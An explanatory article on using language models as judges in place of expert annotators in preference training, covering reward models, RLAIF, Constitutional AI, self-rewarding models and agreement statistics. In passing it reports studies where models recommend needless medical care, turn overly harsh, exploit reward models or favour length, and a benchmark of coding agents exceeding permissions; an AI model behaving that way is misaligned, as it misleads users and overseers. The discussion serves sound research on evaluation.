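# Language models as judges in place of experts in preference training

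## Preference training and the people who label for it

Preference training is a late stage in making a language model. The model can already predict text and reply to questions, and this stage shifts it towards the kinds of answer that somebody judged better. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became famous with the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022. Developers ask for comparisons because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). At first people made the comparisons, but many now come from a second language model, which researchers call a judge.

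### One question, from two answers to a changed model

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore back. The model being trained, called the policy, writes two answers. The first tells her to avoid ibuprofen, because taking it with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding, and to ask her pharmacist about paracetamol instead. The second tells her that a few days of ibuprofen with food is fine for most people, then adds four clearly described stretches and wishes her a quick recovery.

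A labeller reads two answers to a question and picks the better one. The question, the preferred answer and the rejected answer together form a preference label. The label doesn't record the reason for the choice, and it usually doesn't record how much better the preferred answer was. Lambert (2026) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that even when labellers mark the strength of their preference on a scale, developers often reduce it to a win or loss before training.

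Developers collect thousands of such labels and commonly use them to train a reward model. This is a language model with its usual output layer removed and a new one in its place that produces a single number, a score for a given answer to a given question. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores of the two answers, the probability that a labeller prefers answer 1 is the logistic function of the difference:

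$$P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

If the reward model scores the warfarin warning at 2.0 and the ibuprofen answer at 0.8, the difference is 1.2, and the formula gives a 77% chance that a labeller prefers the warning. Scores of 102.0 and 100.8 would give the same 77%, so the labels can only determine differences between scores.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices more probable. The loss for each label is $-\log$ of the probability that the reward model gave to the labeller's choice, which is 0.26 if the labeller picks the warning and 1.46 if the labeller picks ibuprofen. The push on the gap between the two scores is proportional to one minus that probability, which is 0.23 in the first case and 0.77 in the second. In this example, a mistaken label that contradicts a correct reward model therefore pushes more than three times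 as hard as a correct label that confirms it.

The labels can reach the policy by several routes.

- **Reinforcement learning on a reward model.** The policy writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty for moving away from the starting model limits how far the policy can go in exploiting the reward model's weaknesses.
- **Direct preference optimisation (DPO).** This method does without a separate reward model and works on the labelled pairs themselves. It raises the policy's probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the starting model.
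- **Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO).** This is a form of reinforcement learning in which the policy writes several answers to the same question, and each answer counts as good or bad according to how its score compares with the group's average. The scores can come from a reward model or straight from a judge.

The choice of method makes some difference. *ProMedical* (2026), a project that trained an eight-billion-parameter model on medical questions, reports an overall score of 76.4 for GRPO and 72.1 for DPO on its own benchmark, with both using preferences from the same scoring scheme. But none of these methods can detect a wrong label. If the labeller had picked the ibuprofen answer, each would have made the policy more likely to give it.

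### Lay annotators and experts

Whether the labeller picks the warning depends a good deal on who the labeller is. A lay annotator has no qualification in the field the answer concerns, and typically works through a crowdsourcing platform or a labelling firm. A lay annotator is enough for many questions, because anyone with a search engine can check the answers. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on model answers, in which somebody asked who the president of South Africa was. One model named Jacob Zuma, and the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added a reminder to check recent sources. The person preferred the second answer.

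The warfarin pair is harder to judge because the dangerous answer is more pleasant to read and its main claim is true of most people. A lay annotator who has never heard of the interaction can judge the answers only by tone and thoroughness, and the dangerous answer is better on both.

An expert, meaning a person qualified in the field such as a physician, lawyer or dietitian, catches the error at once. The expert also notices that neither answer tells the patient which signs of bleeding should send her to hospital, an omission readers can spot only if they know the answer should include this information. Practitioners also apply professional standards, such as how firmly to advise and when to refer, that they can't always write down. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) suggest that legal work has similar qualities, such as persuasive force and strategic judgement, which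 experienced attorneys recognise but struggle to list in advance. They offer this as one possible explanation of their results and do not claim to have isolated it.

Specialist knowledge also matters for checking judges. *ProMedical* classifies the mistakes GPT-4.1 made as a judge before experts corrected it. The paper attributes 17% of these mistakes to a poor grasp of specialised medical definitions, which led the judge to miss real violations.

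*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls expert annotation non-negotiable for evaluating medical advice, but says crowdsourcing is often the only feasible way to collect preferences on a large scale. These recommendations conflict when a project needs a large set of preferences about medical advice.

Price is the obvious obstacle to using experts. Yang and colleagues collected 3,069 judgements from 51 practising lawyers, who spent about 242 hours on them. The researchers valued that time at $48,500, or roughly $16 a judgement. This is an estimate, since many of the lawyers worked without pay. It uses rates of $125 an hour for lawyers recruited by a data company and $1,000 an hour for those at large firms. *Metric Match* (2026) gives a second-hand figure of up to $500 an hour for oncologists.

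Other projects paid far less. *LexPilot* (2026), a Chinese legal benchmark, hired two reviewers with master's degrees in law at $15 an hour, about twice what it paid undergraduates. *ProMedical* paid licensed physicians $4 for each pair of answers, which took them about half an hour, so they earned about $8 an hour. Hourly rates for experts differ by a factor of twenty or more across projects, so any single figure for the cost of an expert label is suspect.

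Lay labels are cheaper than expert labels, but not by as much as the advertised rate suggests. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), which studied a language task that didn't involve preferences, paid crowdworkers $40.98 per 100 examples but had to discard the work of 23 of the 41 workers, which raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable examples.

Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs $1 or more, sometimes above $10, while a label from a leading model costs under one cent. The cost of a model's label depends heavily on the model and on how much text it processes. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates about a quarter of a cent per example for a model run on one's own hardware and 36 cents for GPT-5.2 Pro, an expensive commercial model. The same project paid £0.41 per example labelled by three crowdworkers. An expensive model can therefore be only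 somewhat cheaper than crowdworkers and still cost far less than most experts.

Time may be the harder limit. *ProMedical* has a training set of about 50,000 preference pairs. At half an hour each, labelling them by hand would take 25,000 hours, more than a year of full-time work for all ten of the project's physicians. The physicians instead labelled a benchmark, and experts audited and refined the automated process behind the training data. Simply choosing between two answers is faster than the detailed checking those physicians did. The median comparison in Yang and colleagues' study took 1.92 minutes, and at that pace 50,000 pairs would take about 1,600 hours. A rich laboratory could manage that, provided quick choices are as good as those made with detailed checking.

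Even buyers who can pay for experts cannot always get them on demand. Lambert writes that data vendors are short of supply, and that work in areas such as mathematical reasoning and coding is scheduled weeks ahead. Under a typical contract, the vendor delivers data in weekly batches over about six weeks, and buyers expect to discard a larger share of the early batches. A small contract costs around $500,000. An industry has grown to meet the demand. *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’* (Angelo, 2026) reports that the recruiter Mercor hired 30,000 contractors in a year and claims to pay them $86 an hour on average. *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* (Hornstein and Weinberg) reports that annualised revenue from this work has reached nearly $1 billion at Handshake, a job site that now supplies lawyers, doctors and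 holders of doctorates to grade model answers.

Even a well-staffed panel would be too slow for reinforcement learning, because the answers that need scores do not exist until training is under way. *ProMedical* prepared 10,000 questions for this stage and drew eight answers to each, or 80,000 answers in a single pass. No group of physicians could score that many fast enough to keep training going, so a model has to apply expert judgment in their place.

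Experts also disagree with one another, so the single expert's verdict that a model would replace is itself uncertain. *ProMedical* sent disputed pairs to a third, senior physician. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical triage, used the majority of three independent physician readings for each baseline case, which triples the price of a label. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study sided with the majority of the other lawyers in only 66.2% of comparisons, though they were usually reading different versions of the documents.

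### A judge in the expert's place

A judge is a language model that developers prompt or train to score answers or choose between them. Given the warfarin question and the two answers, it returns a verdict in seconds. Developers can use that verdict as a preference label or as a reward, a procedure called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). When can such a verdict replace an expert's in training?

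Lambert reports that labels from models perform about as well as human ones in academic work, while the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. As a rule of thumb, he says human data is "high-noise and low-bias" and model-made data is the reverse. Noise tends to average out across labelers. If one pharmacist in ten mislabels the warfarin pair because she is tired, the other nine outvote her. But a model judge that overrates friendly answers that stretch the truth will do so on every similar pair, and buying more of its labels only reinforces the mistake in the reward model.

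The rule is too favorable to people, though. Lay annotators who have never heard of the interaction will all err in the same direction. Experts share biases too. Yang and colleagues had lawyers compare documents written to be better or worse, then repeated some comparisons with the lengths reversed. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance accuracy in picking the better document was associated with its length. The estimate assumes that being longer helps the better document as much as being shorter hurts it, and in law a longer document may well be better. Still, expert labels are imperfect, and a fair test of a judge has to allow for that.

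Judges are used mostly for evaluation rather than training. Far more people evaluate models than train them, as Lambert observes, and a judge is a cheap way to score a finished model's answers. An error in evaluation misleads whoever reads the results and can also lead a developer to release the wrong version. But it doesn't change the model's parameters, and anyone who kept the answers can have physicians score them again.

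In preference training, the model being trained learns the judge's errors. Gourabathina and colleagues tested five models as triage advisers and found that most of them recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did. Those models were not acting as judges, but a judge with the same bias would score over-cautious chatbots too highly in an evaluation. If that judge were used in training, it would reward needless referrals, and the trained model would make more of them, which the judge would keep rewarding. Correcting the scores afterwards would not change what the trained model tells patients. Developers would have to train it again with better labels.

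## How a judge's verdict becomes a training signal

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025) gives the example of a 32,000-token vocabulary, for which each step produces 32,000 probabilities that add up to 1. A reader of the judge's verdict sees only the token that came out, but the probabilities are more useful to a developer, who can use them to distinguish a judge that put 95% on the winning answer from one that put 55% on it and was close to guessing.

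Developers can use a judge to label pairs of answers before reinforcement learning begins, as a human annotator would, or to score each answer the policy generates during training. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) tried both at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*.

### Labelling pairs

The judge's prompt has up to four parts. The first is a preamble that describes the task. For summaries of Reddit posts, the short preamble describes the model as an expert rater whose task is to choose the better of two summaries. The long one defines coherence, accuracy and coverage, much as instructions to human annotators do. The second part, which is optional, contains worked examples with their verdicts. The third contains the post and the two summaries, numbered 1 and 2. The prompt ends with "Preferred Summary=", so the natural next token is "1" or "2".

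The developer reads the model's log-probabilities for those two tokens, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$, and ignores the rest of the vocabulary:

$$p_1 = \frac{e^{\ell_1}}{e^{\ell_1} + e^{\ell_2}}$$

Suppose the judge gets the warfarin question with the warning as answer 1 and the ibuprofen answer as answer 2, and the log-probabilities are −0.25 and −2.25, or about 78% and 11%. The rest goes to tokens that name neither answer. After rescaling, the warning gets 88%.

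That figure may partly reflect the warning's position in the prompt. Judges tend to favour an answer because of where it appears, a fault known as position bias, so Lee and colleagues had the judge compare every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. Suppose the warning gets only 55% when it comes second. The two figures average 72%, which becomes a soft label of 0.72 for the warning and 0.28 for the ibuprofen answer. A judge that responded only to position, giving 90% to whichever answer came first, would produce a label of 0.50 for each.

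Position bias is substantial. Lee and colleagues measured how often a judge chose the same position after the two answers were swapped, and so picked a different answer each time. The largest of their three PaLM 2 models (Google's model family at the time) did so on 18% of pairs, the middle one on 21% and the smallest on 56%. In these cases, the largest model nearly always chose the first answer, while the other two nearly always chose the second. A fixed correction for bias toward the first answer would therefore have made the two smaller models worse. Asking in both orders works whichever position the judge favors, but it doubles the number of queries and doesn't correct a preference for the friendlier answer that holds in both orders.

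The reward model learns from soft labels through a small change to the loss described earlier. Each of the two possible outcomes now counts in proportion to its share of the label:

$$L = -\left[\,0.72 \log \sigma(r_1 - r_2) + 0.28 \log \sigma(r_2 - r_1)\,\right]$$

In the earlier example, the gap between the two scores was 1.2, which implied a 77% preference for the warning. If an annotator had simply chosen the warning, training would keep widening that gap, however large it became. With the soft label of 72%, training instead narrows the gap slightly until it reaches 0.94, where the formula also gives 72%.

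Soft labels also limit the damage from mistakes the judge makes with low confidence. If the judge had preferred the ibuprofen answer with 60% confidence, the training update in the wrong direction would have been about half as strong as with a hard label, which records only the judge's choice. At 95% confidence, the update would have been almost as strong as with a hard label.

DPO in its usual form needs a winner and a loser, so a developer who uses it treats the 72% as a win, the same as 100%. Patel describes an even cruder method, rejection sampling, in which the policy writes several answers and the developer fine-tunes it on the highest-ranked one.

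### Scoring answers as the policy writes them

A reward model typically learns from answers that the policy wrote before reinforcement learning began. As training changes the policy, its answers drift from those examples and the reward model's scores become less reliable, a problem that Lee and colleagues call staleness. A developer can periodically label fresh pairs and train a new reward model, but this takes time. Their alternative, direct RLAIF, skips the reward model and has the judge score every new answer.

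The prompt asks for a score from 1 to 10. Again the developer does not simply take the number the judge would write. Instead the procedure reads the probability of each possible score, rescales the ten probabilities to add up to 1, and computes the average they imply:

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid y, x)$$

Here $x$ is the question and $y$ is the answer. Suppose that for the warning, the judge assigns a probability of 20% to a score of 7, 50% to 8 and 30% to 9. For the ibuprofen answer, it assigns 10% to 6, 30% to 7, 50% to 8 and 10% to 9. The most likely score is 8 in both cases, so a developer who kept only the written number would see a tie. The probability-weighted scores are 8.1 for the warning and 7.6 for the ibuprofen answer. The last step rescales these scores to run from −1 to 1. If the rescaling is linear, they become 0.58 and 0.47.

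Training adjusts the policy according to the difference between an answer's reward and the expected reward. Lee and colleagues used REINFORCE, an older and simpler reinforcement learning method, with a second network that predicts the reward. If that network predicts 0.52, the warning scores slightly above the prediction and becomes more probable, while the ibuprofen answer scores slightly below it and becomes less probable. Here too, a penalty discourages the policy from moving away from the starting model.

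Labelling pairs requires the judge only before reinforcement learning, so a developer can use a large one. Direct scoring requires the judge for every answer in the run, and Lee and colleagues used their smallest model for it to save computing costs. In a field like medicine, direct scoring also requires the judge to know more. A judge comparing two answers side by side can learn about the bleeding risk from the warning, but a judge that sees only the ibuprofen answer must already know about the interaction.

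### Constitutional AI

The use of a model's verdicts in place of human preference labels goes back to Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The researchers wanted to train an assistant, without human labels for harm, to decline harmful requests. They wrote 16 principles, the "constitution" of the title, and had a language model apply them. The paper also gave RLAIF its name.

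Training began with self-correction. A model trained only to be helpful answered prompts that crowdworkers had designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. The researchers then had the model go through four rounds of criticising its answer against a randomly drawn principle and rewriting it. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewrites, which gave them a policy that already behaved tolerably and left less to discover through reinforcement learning.

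The new policy then wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and the judge received the conversation, one principle and the two answers, labeled A and B. One of the principles asks which answer a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. Bai and colleagues used the judge's rescaled probabilities of "A" and "B" as soft labels, which they found worked much better than a simple choice of A or B. They produced 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness in this way, mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, and trained one reward model on both. People still decided what counted as helpful and wrote the principles.

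When a judge reasoned before answering, its reasoning usually included the winner, so the probability of the final letter was near 0 or 1 even in doubtful cases. Policies trained on these labels gave more extreme answers. To correct this, the researchers clamped every probability to between 40% and 60%. A 99% verdict trains the reward model toward a score gap of 4.6, but clamping it to 60% reduces that target to 0.4. The drawback is that a clear case and a fairly doubtful one can end up with the same label.

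Crowdworkers judged the finished assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm, without much loss of helpfulness. But the comparison isn't clean, because the instructions for the human labels differed from those for the final test. When the team collected the labels, it simply asked workers to choose the less harmful answer, which probably favoured evasive replies. In the final test, it told workers to prefer replies that engaged with the question and explained the objection.

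Too much training on the judge's labels made some models overly harsh, or led them to attach the same comforting formula ("you are valid, valued, and cared for") to most replies. Bai and colleagues rewrote some of the principles to discourage over-reaction, and the answers seemed to improve. With human annotators, the same correction would have required new instructions and another round of labelling.

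### The comparison with human labels

*Constitutional AI* changed several things at once, so it could not show whether a judge's labels are as good as people's. Lee and colleagues changed the labels and kept nearly everything else the same. They first circulated the work in 2023, and its models are now several generations old, but it remains a useful case because they also measured people's opinions of the policy trained with those labels.

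The experiments covered three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. Each task used an existing public set of answer pairs with human labels, with about 92,000 pairs for summaries and over 40,000 training pairs for each kind of dialogue. One reward model learned from the human labels and another from PaLM 2 Large's verdicts on the same pairs. The policies were copies of PaLM 2 Extra-Small, a much smaller model. The baseline was this small model after supervised training on example summaries or general instructions, but before reinforcement learning. Human raters then ranked about 2,000 sets of answers, with three raters per set.

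| Result | As rated | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: RLAIF preferred to baseline | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: RLHF preferred to baseline | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLAIF preferred to baseline | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLHF preferred to baseline | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 52% | 50% |
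| Harmless dialogue: harmless answers, RLAIF | 88% | 91% |
| Harmless dialogue: harmless answers, RLHF | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless dialogue: harmless answers, baseline | 64% | 64% |

On summaries and helpful dialogue, raters had no significant preference between the policy trained on a model's labels and the one trained on people's labels. On harmless dialogue, the policy trained on the model's labels did significantly better. But the raters in that test marked each answer only as harmless or harmful, so a policy that refused everything would have scored 100%.

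The right-hand column is a statistical estimate of what the raters would have preferred had the answers been equally long. The trained policies' summaries averaged over 160 characters, and the baseline's averaged 132. By this estimate, more than half of the summary policies' advantage over the baseline was associated with the extra length. More importantly here, the two kinds of label remain tied after the correction. Lee and colleagues also tried a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, but dropped it because neither kind of label gave a meaningful improvement after correcting for length.

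Lee and colleagues then measured how often the judge's labels matched the human ones. On summaries, the largest PaLM 2 model agreed with the human label on 78.0% of pairs, the middle one on 73.8% and the smallest on 62.7%. An earlier study had found that human annotators of these summaries agreed with one another 73–77% of the time. The largest judge therefore looks as reliable as a person, but this comparison probably overstates its reliability because they tested it only on pairs where the annotator had expressed high confidence. On dialogue, where they applied no such filter, the best prompts produced 69.1% agreement for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness.

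The wording of the prompt made less difference than the size of the model. Asking the judge to explain its view, then adding the explanation to the prompt before reading off the probabilities, raised agreement on summaries by about one percentage point. Worked examples helped only on harmless dialogue. They lowered agreement on summaries, from 77.4% to 69.8% with eight examples.

Experiments conflict on how good a judge has to be. In one, Lee and colleagues trained two summary policies on labels from the same large judge, using a different prompt for each. The labels agreed with people's judgments 76.1% of the time under one prompt and 78.0% under the other. Raters preferred the policy trained on the better labels 59% of the time, or 55% after the length correction, which is a large difference for a gap of about two points in agreement.

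In another experiment, the judge was the smallest model, the same size as the policy. It had disagreed with the human label on more than a third of pairs and contradicted itself on more than half. Raters still preferred the resulting policy to the baseline 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the large judge's policy, and the length-corrected figure was 59% for both. Order swapping may explain part of this, since a pair on which the judge follows position tends to get a label near 50%, which adds little error to the reward model's training. Comparing policies with a weak baseline is also a less sensitive test than comparing two trained policies with each other.

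A reward model's accuracy on held-out human labels was a poor guide to the quality of the policy trained with it. In all three tasks, the reward models trained on human labels were more accurate than those trained on the judge's labels (79.3% against 74.2% on summaries), yet their policies did no better. In the experiment with two prompts, people preferred the policy trained with the less accurate reward model. Lee and colleagues concluded that a reward model should be judged by training a policy with it and showing the results to people.

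Direct scoring did at least as well as training a reward model first. With the smallest model as judge, raters preferred the directly scored summary policy to the baseline 74% of the time, and to the policy trained through a reward model 60% of the time (56% after the length correction). On helpful dialogue, the directly scored policy beat the baseline 66% of the time. The judge and the starting policy in the dialogue test were the same checkpoint, so the judge had no information that the policy lacked. The gain presumably came from the model being better at recognising a good answer than at producing one.

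One estimate, based on 2023 list prices for GPT-4 and Google's annotation service, put the cost of a label at 6 cents from a language model judge and 67 cents from a person. This is the source of the common claim that AI feedback is over ten times cheaper than human feedback. The estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators and the higher pay of experts. Lambert's figures for 2026 imply that AI feedback is over a hundred times cheaper.

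Lee and colleagues found no gain from combining human and AI labels. On summarization, a policy trained with a reward model that learned from both beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, a difference that could be due to chance. They tried only one simple mixture, and more selective schemes may do better.

None of the three tasks needed an expert. Anyone who reads a Reddit post can check a summary of it, and the judge has the post in its prompt. But to judge the warfarin question, it needs a fact that is in neither the question nor the ibuprofen answer. Lee and colleagues do not claim that their results carry over to such questions. They warn that the trained model can pick up a judge's biases and amplify them, and they call for extreme caution in medicine, law and employment. They write that human experts trained to apply strict labelling policies should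 remain the gold standard in such fields.

### Models that judge their own answers

The same-checkpoint run raises the possibility that a model could keep improving by training on its own verdicts. Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta tried this in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of judging. The model then wrote four answers to each new question and scored each answer three times on a five-point scale. The researchers averaged the scores, paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, discarded ties, and trained the model on the pairs with DPO. The improved model then judged the next round.

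Both the model's answers and its judging improved over the rounds. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as the evaluator, rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%. Its agreement with human rankings of answers rose from 78.7% to 80.4% and then 81.7%, although no round after the start included new examples of judging. The average answer also grew to more than twice its original length, which Yuan and colleagues acknowledge may explain some of the gain. In a small blind evaluation, they rated the answers themselves and, like GPT-4, found later rounds better.

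Mathematics and logical reasoning barely improved. Yuan and colleagues attribute this partly to their starting examples, which contained little reasoning, and say that the method mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also describes existing self-rewarding methods as poor at mathematics, and proposes that the model judge each step of a solution instead of the whole. These results are discouraging for expert fields, where the judge's knowledge is in doubt. A model that doesn't know about the interaction between warfarin and ibuprofen will not learn about it by marking its own answers. It may also prefer its own writing style, which would bias its judgments.

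### AI feedback in current training

Anthropic still trains its Claude models with a constitution, which is now a long document instead of 16 short principles. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that it plays a crucial role in training, and lists several Claude models among its contributors. In its announcement, Anthropic writes that Claude uses the constitution to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. These rankings serve much the same purpose as the judge's comparisons did in 2022.

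Lambert writes that developers used to compare the probabilities of "A" and "B", but that judges now more commonly reason in writing before they choose. This reintroduces a problem Bai and colleagues had, in which the judge was overconfident in its final letter. Running the judge several times and averaging its verdicts is one way to estimate its uncertainty. When Lee and colleagues tried this with 16 sampled explanations, agreement with people fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how much randomness they allowed. Lambert cites later work in which repeated sampling gave better estimates, so Lee and colleagues' result may not hold for newer judges.

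Few developers rely on AI feedback alone. NVIDIA, for example, has trained its Nemotron models on a mixture of human preference data bought from the labelling firm Scale AI and feedback from language models. Lambert advises newcomers to start with AI feedback and expect to add human data as a project grows. He also thinks most developers needn't train their own judge, because the leading models are already trained extensively for the task. He makes an exception for work that depends on private information absent from the public internet. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, makes a wider exception for fields where a general judge lacks the knowledge, and attributes the benefit of specialised judges to the evidence and criteria they receive from the field. Medical records are one of its examples.

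Comparisons have also moved into reinforcement learning itself. In *AudioRSI* (2026), a project on models that reason about sound, the policy writes several answers to a question and a copy of the same model compares them in pairs. A win counts 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0, and an answer's reward is its average result against the others:

$$R(s_k) = \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{j \neq k} r(s_k, s_j)$$

With four answers to the warfarin question, a warning that beats two of the others and ties with the third gets (1 + 1 + 0.5)/3, or 0.83. The method suits cases where a judge would give every answer an 8 but can still pick the better of two. It needs more calls to the judge, because eight answers make 28 pairs, or 56 comparisons if the developer runs each pair in both orders. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses a similar win rate, but its judge is a frozen copy of the starting model and compares the answers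 on one written criterion at a time.

A judge that changes along with the policy can drift. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a paper on coding agents, measured this by comparing the policy's own verdicts on 200 pairs with those of a separate model, Kimi K2.5, every ten training steps. Agreement, measured by an F1 score on which 1 is perfect, was mostly between 0.6 and 0.7 and fell somewhat towards the end, but the trained agents kept improving. Because the reference was another language model, the scores don't show which model was right when the two disagreed.

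Feedback can also be text rather than a number. Lambert describes how Cursor, a maker of programming tools, trained its Composer 2.5 model by having the model review its own coding attempts against a list of common bugs. When the model finds a bug, it inserts a hint into the text, and training then pushes it to write what it would have written if it had seen the hint.

In the coding and audio projects, the judge is one of two checks. The coding agents' judge compares two solutions that have both passed every test and picks the one that took the more sensible approach. *AudioRSI* adds the judge's reward to a separate reward for the correct final answer. A mistaken judge in either project may reward a clumsy route to a correct result, but the tests or the answer key still catch a wrong result. No test suite exists for the advice to the patient on warfarin, so a developer who trained on her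 question using only a judge would have no other way to catch the judge's error.

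## What an agreement rate does and does not show

Before training on a judge's verdicts, a developer can have people label a sample of the same pairs and measure the agreement rate, which is the share of pairs on which the judge and the people give the same verdict. The figure still cited most often comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which reported that GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with one another.

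### The 80% on MT-Bench

MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding. Six models answered them, ranging from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, then compared the answers in pairs and cast about 3,000 votes. Zheng and colleagues call these raters experts, but most were closer to skilled lay annotators, because each judged at least 20 randomly chosen questions, which need not have matched the rater's own subject.

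Both the raters and GPT-4 could declare a tie. GPT-4 also judged each pair in both orders, and Zheng and colleagues counted a verdict that changed with the order as a tie. On first-turn answers, GPT-4 agreed with a randomly chosen rater in 66% of comparisons, and two raters agreed with each other in 63%. Without the comparisons that had a tie on either side, these figures rose to 85% and 81%. The well-known 85% figure therefore covers only 859 of 1,343 comparisons and excludes those where GPT-4's verdict changed with the order. Random guessing would produce 33% agreement with ties included and 50% without them.

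The agreement rate also depends on which models wrote the answers. As the gap in quality between two models widened, GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% to nearly 100%. In preference training, both answers often come from the same policy, so agreement on those pairs is probably closer to 70%.

These results are now out of date. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench in March and April 2026. JudgeBench has 350 pairs labelled for objective correctness, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer. The table gives raw agreement for five of the judges.

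| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 83.2% | 66.7% | 88.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 84.1% | 66.4% | 89.2% |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 83.6% | 81.2% | 94.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 84.8% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 84.9% | 96.4% | 95.6% |

These models' scores are close together on MT-Bench, and GPT-4's 85% from 2023 would still put it near the top. This is probably because the raters disagree with one another too often for any judge to score much higher. The models' scores are further apart on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth of 21 on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, so a good score for matching people's preferences is weak evidence that a judge can spot the correct answer. The scoring method also matters. The original paper, *JudgeBench* (2024), reported 56.6% for a GPT-4o judge, ten points below Norman and colleagues'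 figure for the same model, probably because the prompts and scoring rules differed.

RewardBench is nearly saturated. Models score about 20 points lower on its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), partly because most cases there have one good answer and three worse ones (*Beyond Rubrics*, 2026). Guessing scores 25% on these cases. A judge that prefers the good answer to each worse one 90% of the time, independently, will prefer it to all three only 73% of the time.

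### Correcting for chance

Two raters who both favour the same model will often agree even if neither can tell a good answer from a bad one. Suppose an expert and a judge compare the same 100 pairs of answers from models A and B. Each prefers model A's answer in 80 pairs, and they agree on 70.

| | Judge prefers A | Judge prefers B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert prefers A** | 65 | 15 | 80 |
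| **Expert prefers B** | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

If the judge had picked A in 80 pairs at random, it would have matched the expert on A in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs and on B in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, for 68% in total. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room above chance the judge has covered. With $p_o$ for observed agreement and $p_e$ for agreement expected by chance,

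$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.70 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} \approx 0.06$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. This judge picked B in only 5 of the 20 pairs in which the expert preferred B. A judge that always picked A would have a higher raw agreement rate, 80%, but a kappa of 0.

Kappa depends on how the researcher names the options. Suppose the researcher shows the two answers in each of the same 100 pairs in random order and records the verdicts as "first answer" and "second answer" instead of A and B. Each option then wins about half the time, so chance agreement falls to 50% and the same 70 matches give a kappa of 0.40. Both values are correct. The 0.06 measures how well the judge identifies the pairs that B, the usually weaker model, won. The 0.40 also credits the judge for usually picking A, which is usually better.

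Researchers often call a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 moderate agreement and one of 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, a convention from 1977 that *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) follows. By that convention, the best judge on MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reaches only moderate agreement. Norman and colleagues report a kappa of 0.51 for it and raw agreement of 84.9%, and they found gaps of 34 to 41 points between the two measures for all 21 judges. Chance agreement, which they give as the reason, can explain only part of the gaps. They describe the three verdicts on MT-Bench (A, B and tie) as balanced, which would put chance agreement at 33% and turn 84.9% into a kappa of 0.77. Much of the gap probably comes from ties, because their raw figure excludes pairs that people called ties and their kappa apparently includes them.

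Kappa can also mislead when one verdict is rare. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their permissions, reports a kappa of 0.85 between Gemini 3 Flash and human annotators on one type of violation, and about zero on two types that rarely occurred, despite high raw agreement. Suppose an expert flags 2 dangerous answers in 100 and the judge flags 2 different ones. They agree on 96%, and kappa is −0.02. The judge missed both dangerous answers, which the 96% doesn't show, but the kappa is based on only four flagged answers. A developer who wants to know whether a judge catches rare dangerous advice needs a sample with many more examples of it.

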